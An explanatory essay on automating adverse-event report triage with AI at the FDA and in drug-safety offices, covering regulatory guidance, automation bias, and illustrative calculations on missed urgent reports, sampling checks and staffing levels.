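On 11 March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which is replacing the drug database and several others. The agency had been processing about six million reports a year in seven databases, covering products from vaccines to pet food. The FDA says AEMS includes AI tools that redact private details and turn documents into data, but the agency's description doesn't mention any AI that judges how serious an event was or whether the product caused it.

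In an April 2026 press release, the software supplier ThinkTrends says its AI takes in emails, scanned documents and handwritten forms, classifies and codes the reports, and converts them into structured data. The company gives no accuracy figures and does not explain what "classified" means, which could refer to the type of product or to something closer to triage.

Coding can affect triage even if no software ranks the reports. Suppose coding software misreads a handwritten "liver failure" as "liver function" and codes the event as an abnormal test result. A reviewer who later searches for liver failure won't find the report and has no reason to open the original form. This omission error could occur before anyone makes a medical judgement.

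The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the FDA, publishes an annual inventory of its AI systems. According to the 2024 entry for the duplicate finder, *Artificial Intelligence-based Deduplication Algorithm for Classification of Duplicate Reports*, the FDA applies it to all past and incoming drug reports, mainly to keep duplicates from distorting statistical searches for new risks. HHS lists the tool's stage as "Implementation and Assessment".

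It is less clear how far the FDA uses software to prioritise reports. HHS's *Information Visualization Platform (InfoViP) to Support Analysis of adverse event reports*, another 2024 entry, describes a tool that helps reviewers set priorities and classifies reports by the quality of their information. The inventory lists InfoViP as still in development, but *Official* (Eglovitch, 2024), a trade news report, quotes Robert Ball of the FDA as saying the agency launched it in 2022. Ball and colleagues mention pilots of their decision-support tools, so reviewers may have been using early versions while development continued.

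The inventory lists InfoViP as neither safety-impacting nor rights-impacting. That classification is easier to accept for the tool's timeline of a patient's symptoms than for a label that may lead a busy reviewer to leave a report until last.

In 2024 the FDA was also developing a language model that would let reviewers query vaccine reports, according to HHS's *LLM-Assisted VAERS Analyses*. In a separate trial, the FDA tried to produce the best possible AI-written summaries of adverse event reports. In its account of that work, the agency warns that language models can give convincing answers that are partly or wholly invented, and it makes human reviewers responsible for auditing and correcting the text. Reviewers can do that only by reading the original report, which takes much of the time the summary was supposed to save.

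### Detecting drug reactions at the bedside

Hospital staff have to notice a drug reaction before anyone can report it. Software can help by searching the patient's record for signs of one, such as a sudden fall in kidney function or an order for naloxone, the antidote to opioids. The patient needs care just as urgently whether or not the drug's label already lists the reaction.

Anaphylaxis shows how difficult detection can be. Existing algorithms that search health records for it have a precision of 63 per cent, according to the FDA's 2025 presentation, below the 80 per cent that the agency needed. This means that 37 of every 100 patients they identify did not have anaphylaxis. Researchers use these algorithms to study past cases, where false matches mostly distort statistics, but a false match in a live alert would interrupt a nurse. Precision also doesn't measure how many cases the algorithms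 miss.

Language models could catch reactions that fixed rules miss, for example by connecting a new rash in a nurse's note with a drug the patient started two days earlier. They can also overlook known dangers. *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events* (2025), a review, reports that GPT-4 missed several clinically significant drug interactions in simulated cases. Newer models may do better. The review recommends that every alert go to a clinician and that software never change a patient's drugs by itself. This guards against false alarms but not against missed interactions, because those produce no alert for the clinician to review.

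## What does the FDA's reasoning imply for automating adverse-event triage?

The FDA's test for decision support applies directly at the bedside, where software that tells a clinician how to treat a dangerous drug reaction will usually be a medical device. The test applies only by analogy in a drug-safety office, because the software there sorts reports and doesn't advise anyone on a patient's care. The analogy suggests that the main danger in such an office is an omission error, in which the software labels an urgent report as routine and nobody reads it closely.

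### Digoxin before and after the dose

Digoxin, a heart drug, can poison patients at doses not far above the helpful ones, and low potassium or magnesium raises the risk. In one FDA example, software flags low potassium or magnesium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, and this can count as non-device decision support. In another, software uses a patient's symptoms, earlier diagnosis and blood digoxin level to assess the likelihood of digoxin poisoning, and indicates an antidote if the risk is high. The FDA considers this second program a device because it gives a specific output or directive and supports a time-critical decision.

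A doctor who sees the potassium warning can look up the result behind it and hold back the prescription while deciding what to do. In a suspected poisoning, the drug is already in the patient's body and may be disturbing the heartbeat. The doctor therefore has less time to review the second program's output and more to check, since nausea and confusion have many other causes.

Software that gives other warnings before the first dose can also be non-device. The FDA's examples include software that identifies known drug interactions, allergies, and illnesses that make a drug unsafe, such as asthma in a patient who is about to receive certain beta blockers. The FDA doesn't explain why the asthma warning passes Criterion 3, which it might seem to fail because it amounts to a single instruction not to prescribe the drug. It may pass because it rules out one option and leaves the doctor to choose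 another.

These warnings must still meet Criterion 4. The interaction software in the FDA's example draws on current product labels or other up-to-date, peer-reviewed sources, so a doctor could read the passage that supports a warning. A language model that warned of an interaction without citing a source would not fit that description.

The examples suggest how the FDA would classify tools that the guidance doesn't mention. Software that reads a nurse's note about swelling lips and raises an alarm for anaphylaxis closely resembles the sepsis alarm, so it would almost certainly be a device. But if a patient develops a mild rash on his third day in hospital, a program might list the four drugs he started that week and what each label says about rashes. His doctor has time to read the list and the labels, so this program could be non-device.

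Software that looks for kidney damage from drugs is harder to classify. The FDA says that a program using a series of troponin tests (blood tests for heart damage) over 24 hours analyses a pattern and therefore fails Criterion 1. A program that compares kidney tests from several days might fail for the same reason, even if the doctor has hours to review its output. Yet the program that suggests intravenous fluids from daily blood chemistry can pass.

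### Why a safety office falls outside the test

Criterion 4 concerns recommendations that a professional might use "to make a clinical diagnosis or treatment decision regarding an individual patient". A reviewer who receives the report about the antibiotic days later makes no such decision. The patient has already recovered, and the reviewer has to determine whether the company must notify the FDA within 15 days. Software that helps with this generally isn't a medical device, so it needs no exemption. It could be one if the maker also intended it to warn the patient's doctor against a second dose.

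The company is legally required to report adverse events on time, whatever technology it uses. If a report is late because software mislabelled it, the FDA holds the company responsible, just as it would if an employee had misfiled it.

### Guidance on AI in drug safety

The closest thing to an FDA policy on adverse-event triage software is *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, a draft the agency issued in January 2025. It covers AI that produces information to support decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. One of its examples is AI that identifies, evaluates and processes adverse-event information about marketed drugs.

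The draft excludes AI that only makes internal work more efficient, as long as this doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of studies. A company could reasonably argue that this exclusion covers sorting a queue if staff read every report in time anyway, but not if reports at the bottom go unread, since patients may then keep taking a drug with an unrecognised danger.

The FDA's draft rates a model's risk on two scales. Model influence is how much the model contributes to a decision compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the results of a wrong decision would be, and the FDA recommends also considering how likely those results are.

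In one of the draft's hypothetical examples, a company is testing a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. An AI model predicts each participant's risk, and those it rates as low-risk go home instead of spending 24 hours under observation in hospital. The model's influence is high because it alone determines who goes home. The consequence of a wrong decision is also high because a participant could have the reaction at home, so the FDA rates the model as high-risk.

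In the other example, an AI system inspects the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer separately measures a sample of vials from each batch, which lowers the model's influence and reduces the overall risk to medium.

A program that labels safety reports as routine resembles the model that sends participants home, at least if nobody reads the routine reports. In both cases, a reassuring label causes harm by leading people to stop looking. A model's influence roughly corresponds to the level of automation in the test for decision support. The draft has no separate scale for urgency, but urgency affects influence because a reviewer with no time to read a report has only the label to go on. The model then has high influence regardless of the written procedure.

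The FDA may not learn how a company's software sorts reports until an inspection. Companies generally keep the documents on their drug-safety procedures and show them to the agency on request. The draft also lets companies complete its steps without consulting the FDA first. The agency has a programme for discussing AI in drug safety, but companies can't use it to get advice on complying with the reporting rules.

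The FDA still listed the document as a draft in late July 2026. RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* describes an agenda of 85 documents that the FDA's drug centre intends to issue, many carried over from its previous agenda. Bilodeau's *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026) reports that high-level turnover has made it uncertain how quickly the agency's AI strategy will advance.

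In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) also agreed on ten principles for AI across a drug's life, including the period after it goes on sale. EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) calls for validation and oversight in proportion to a model's risk, and for performance tests of the complete system, including how people and the AI interact. The principles don't mention automation bias, but a test of the software alone can't reveal it. A company that has shown only that its software finds 95 per cent of urgent reports hasn't tested how its staff use the software.

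In its December 2025 report, CIOMS warns that people may trust AI too much, especially after it has performed well in testing. It adds that people miss very rare errors more often than frequent ones, so a highly accurate system may need its own kind of monitoring. Its general rule is that some human oversight is always necessary, and that a company that leaves people out of a process should justify this with a risk assessment.

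CIOMS suggests that a company could check a large share of the software's output at first and reduce the checks as confidence grows. That is a sensible use of staff, but complacency develops in the same way. Each reduction gives staff fewer chances to notice if the software gets worse, which is one reason CIOMS wants monitoring to continue even when software outperforms people.

### Days to decide, minutes to read

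A 15-day deadline gives a reviewer ample time to examine any one report, and even the seven-day limit in trials allows several days. Few of these decisions look time-critical by the standards of the FDA's examples, but a large number of reports can use up the available time.

Suppose an office receives 10,000 reports a month and a careful review takes 20 minutes. Reading them all takes 3,333 hours, so the office needs 28 reviewers if each has 120 hours a month for reading. With seven reviewers, it has five minutes per report. Even with the same deadline and no patient waiting in front of them, those reviewers are nearly as hurried as a triage nurse.

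The level of automation depends on what staff do with the reports the software labels routine. They might read them carefully after the urgent ones, skim them, or send them straight into the periodic report to the FDA. In the last case the label is in effect the final decision, even though it could be equally accurate in all three.

A reviewer usually corrects a false alarm after opening the report and seeing that it is routine, which takes 20 minutes. But a wrong "routine" label gives nobody a reason to open the report, which results in an omission error.

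### Twenty-five urgent reports in the routine pile

Suppose 500 of the 10,000 reports are urgent, meaning serious and unexpected. The software flags 475 of them (95 per cent) and wrongly flags 950 of the others. That leaves 8,575 reports in the routine pile, 25 of them urgent. The table assumes that reviewers spend 20 minutes on each flagged report and handle them all correctly. All the figures are illustrative.

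| What reviewers do with the routine pile | Urgent reports missed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Read it carefully and catch 90% of the urgent reports | 2 or 3 | 3,333 hours |
| Trust the label, spend 5 minutes on each report and catch 40% | 15 | 1,190 hours |
| Leave it unread | 25 | 475 hours |
| *No software: reviewers read everything and miss 10% of urgent reports* | 50 | 3,333 hours |

Even the office that leaves the pile unread misses half as many urgent reports as the office without software, and takes a seventh of the time. Automation bias can therefore waste much of the software's potential benefit without making an office worse than it was before. With the same software, reviewers who trust the label miss about six times as many urgent reports as reviewers who read carefully.

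Reading the routine pile carefully saves no time, so few offices would keep doing it. The work is also discouraging, because only one report in 343 in that pile is urgent, compared with one in 20 among all incoming reports. A reviewer who spent 20 minutes on each report would read for an average of about 114 hours, or nearly three working weeks, to find one urgent report. CIOMS expects people to miss errors under these conditions.

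The table's results depend heavily on its assumption about flagged reports. If reviewers wrongly dismissed 10 per cent of the correct flags, they would miss 47 or 48 urgent reports. Even with careful reading of the routine pile, the office would miss 50 in total, as many as without software. The software helps only if reviewers give its flags some weight. An office that leaves the routine pile unread misses fewer urgent reports than it would without software only if its reviewers dismiss fewer than about 5 per cent of the correct flags.

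Counting missed reports can also make the software look safer than it is, because its errors may be related. Suppose 25 patients on a new drug develop the same unusual kidney problem, and the software labels all 25 reports as routine because nothing in its training resembled them. If nobody reads the reports labeled routine, the problem stays hidden. Unaided reviewers who miss one report in ten would probably miss two or three of these and notice the rest. The software's 25 related errors could therefore do more harm than 50 scattered ones. CIOMS describes the late detection of an unexpected danger as rare, but possibly disastrous when many people take the drug.

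### Software that can raise urgency but not lower it

Because wrongly labeling a report "routine" does the most harm, an office could let software raise a report's urgency but require a person to decide whether to lower it. The starting level would then have to come from something other than the software. If staff set it by reading every report, triage becomes safer but the office saves no reading time.

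A simple rule could set the starting level with less work. For example, every report that mentions a death, a hospital stay or a birth defect could start as urgent, and a person would have to read it before anyone lowered its rating. Suppose the rule picks out 3,000 of the 10,000 reports, including 400 of the 500 urgent ones. The software then screens the remaining 7,000, which include the other 100 urgent reports. If it again flags 95 per cent of urgent reports and 10 per cent of the others, it adds 95 urgent reports and 690 false alarms. Staff read 3,785 reports in about 1,262 hours and miss five urgent ones.

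The result depends on whether the rule and the software make unrelated errors. If the 25 reports that the software misses are all among the 100 that the rule misses, the office still misses 25. It would have spent 780 more hours than the office that reads only the software's flags, and found nothing extra. Both the rule and the software could easily miss a vague report that never mentions the hospital.

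CIOMS also raises the possibility of running a second, independent model alongside the main one. If the second model also missed 5 per cent of urgent reports, and its misses were unrelated to the main model's, it would find all but one or two of the 25 that the main model missed in the original example. But two models trained on similar reports are likely to miss similar cases, so an office should test them together before relying on that figure.

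The design also allows automation bias when a person lowers a rating. If the screen shows "probably routine" beside a confirm button, a busy reviewer may click it without reading the report. Before seeing the software's rating, the reviewer could instead record whether the event was serious and whether the drug's label lists it. As at a triage desk, judging first would add little time but would not fully protect against wrong advice.

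### Checking the routine pile

An office that can't read its whole routine pile can read a random sample each month. In the original example, a sample of 500 reports would include one or two urgent ones on average, with almost a one-in-four chance of including none. If the software got worse and flagged only 90 per cent of urgent reports, the sample would include about three. That change is too small to recognise in one month, so a slow decline would take many months to detect. If the software flagged only 50 per cent, the sample would include about 14, and the office would notice at once.

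Reviewers should not know which reports come from the routine pile. If the office mixes the 500 sampled reports with the 1,425 flagged ones and hides the labels, about a quarter of the combined queue is urgent, which gives reviewers good reason to read each report attentively. CIOMS similarly prefers that the people who label cases for test data be blind to the model.

Checking a sample of safety reports protects patients less than checking a sample of vials does in the FDA's example. Vials from one batch come from the same process, so a bad sample can lead the manufacturer to hold back the whole batch. Sampling safety reports shows how often the software is wrong but doesn't find the urgent reports outside the sample. It lowers the model's influence only if a bad result leads someone to review the remaining reports. CIOMS suggests that if software misses signs that cases are serious, staff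 could review every case it labelled as non-serious until they understand and fix the problem.

Sampling measures the software's errors, but if reviewers also read the reports labeled routine, an office needs to know how many of those errors they catch. To combat automation bias, CIOMS suggests inserting simulated false positives into training exercises, which teaches reviewers to question false alarms. Labeling an urgent report "routine" is the more dangerous error. To measure how often reviewers catch it, the office would have to plant mislabeled urgent reports, preferably in the live queue, where reviewers work at their normal speed.

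Suppose the office plants 50 such reports in a month and reviewers catch 20 of them, or 40 per cent. They also find ten real urgent reports in the pile that month. If they catch real ones at the same rate, the pile held about 10 ÷ 0.4, or 25, and they missed 15. With only 50 test cases, the true catch rate could be from about 26 to 54 per cent, so the pile may have held between 19 and 38 real urgent reports. That estimate is imprecise, but the office could still tell reviewers who catch 40 per cent from reviewers who catch 90 per cent.

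The test cases have to resemble the reports that the software gets wrong. Invented reports with obvious clues would make reviewers look better than they are, so past reports that the software mislabelled are a better source. The office also has to remove every test case before it reaches the company's statistics or the FDA. Test cases make urgent reports less rare in the pile, which may keep reviewers more alert. This is good for patients, but the measured catch rate then applies only while the tests continue.

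These methods are proposals, and the catch rates in the examples are invented. The FDA's draft, the joint principles and CIOMS all call for testing people and software together, but CIOMS reports that there is little experience with such studies in drug safety. Planted cases would be an inexpensive way to start.

### Enough time to read

None of these checks works if reviewers have too little time, so an office should set its staffing by how long a proper review takes. Combining a simple rule with software gives staff 3,785 reports to read each month, and a sample of 500 from the rest brings the total to 4,285. At 20 minutes each, the reviews take 1,428 hours a month and require 12 reviewers. If the office employs six, each report gets ten minutes. Its written procedure would still describe a full human review, but the catch rates measured with 20 minutes per report would no longer apply.

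Companies will be tempted to use automation to cut staff. In its report, CIOMS expects AI to reduce the number of drug-safety staff that companies need, and possibly the staff's range of experience. CIOMS's page about the project, *Working Group XIV*, warns that automation aimed only at efficiency and financial targets could remove the value that people add.

Cutting too many reviewers would also rule out CIOMS's remedy for software that misses serious cases. If the office with 12 reviewers discovered such a failure, it would have 5,715 unread reports from that month alone. Reading them would take 1,905 hours, the work of 16 more reviewers for a month. An office that had cut its staff from 28 reviewers to 12 would need an agreement to borrow trained reviewers from elsewhere.

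The number of reports can also rise suddenly, for instance after news coverage of a suspected danger. If it doubles and the staff stays the same, the time available for each report halves, just when a new problem may be emerging. The office could decide in advance to bring in more reviewers or postpone other work when the average time per report falls below 15 minutes. Without such a rule, reviewers are likely to spend less time on the reports that the software has labeled routine.
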